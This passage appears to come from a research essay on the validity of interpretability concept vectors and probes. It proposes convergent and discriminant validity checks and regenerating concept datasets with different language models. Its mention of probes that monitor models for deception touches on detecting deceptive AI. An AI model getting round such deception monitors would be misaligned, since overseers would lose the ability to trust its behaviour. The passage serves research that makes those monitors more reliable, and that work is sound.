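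Researchers in vision and NLP also shared training data, such as ImageNet and MultiNLI, but they used the resulting models differently from how interpretability researchers use concept vectors. An NLI model that learns a bad shortcut is a worse product, and new test items can reveal the fault. Interpretability researchers use a concept vector to make claims about how another model works, so the same fault can make those claims wrong, and other researchers may then use the vector to steer that model or monitor it for deception.

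A method from the social sciences is useful here because it needs no agreed ground truth. Results from tests of the same thing should be similar (*convergent validity*), and more similar than results from tests of different things (*discriminant validity*). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. Interpretability researchers could check whether a set of probes ranks similarly on two deception datasets, and whether the ranking on either is just as similar to the ranking on a dataset about something else, such as harmful requests. Two datasets that share a confound would still pass the first check, so they should come from different authors and different language models.

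Concept datasets are easier to recreate than ImageNet. Recht and colleagues had to recruit workers and search through old photographs to repeat the making of ImageNet. The Toronto group published its prompts, so another group could generate a new ambition dataset with GPT-4o and a second with a different language model, using little human labour. If the probes did well on the first new set and badly on the second, they had probably learned features of GPT-4o's output along with the concept.
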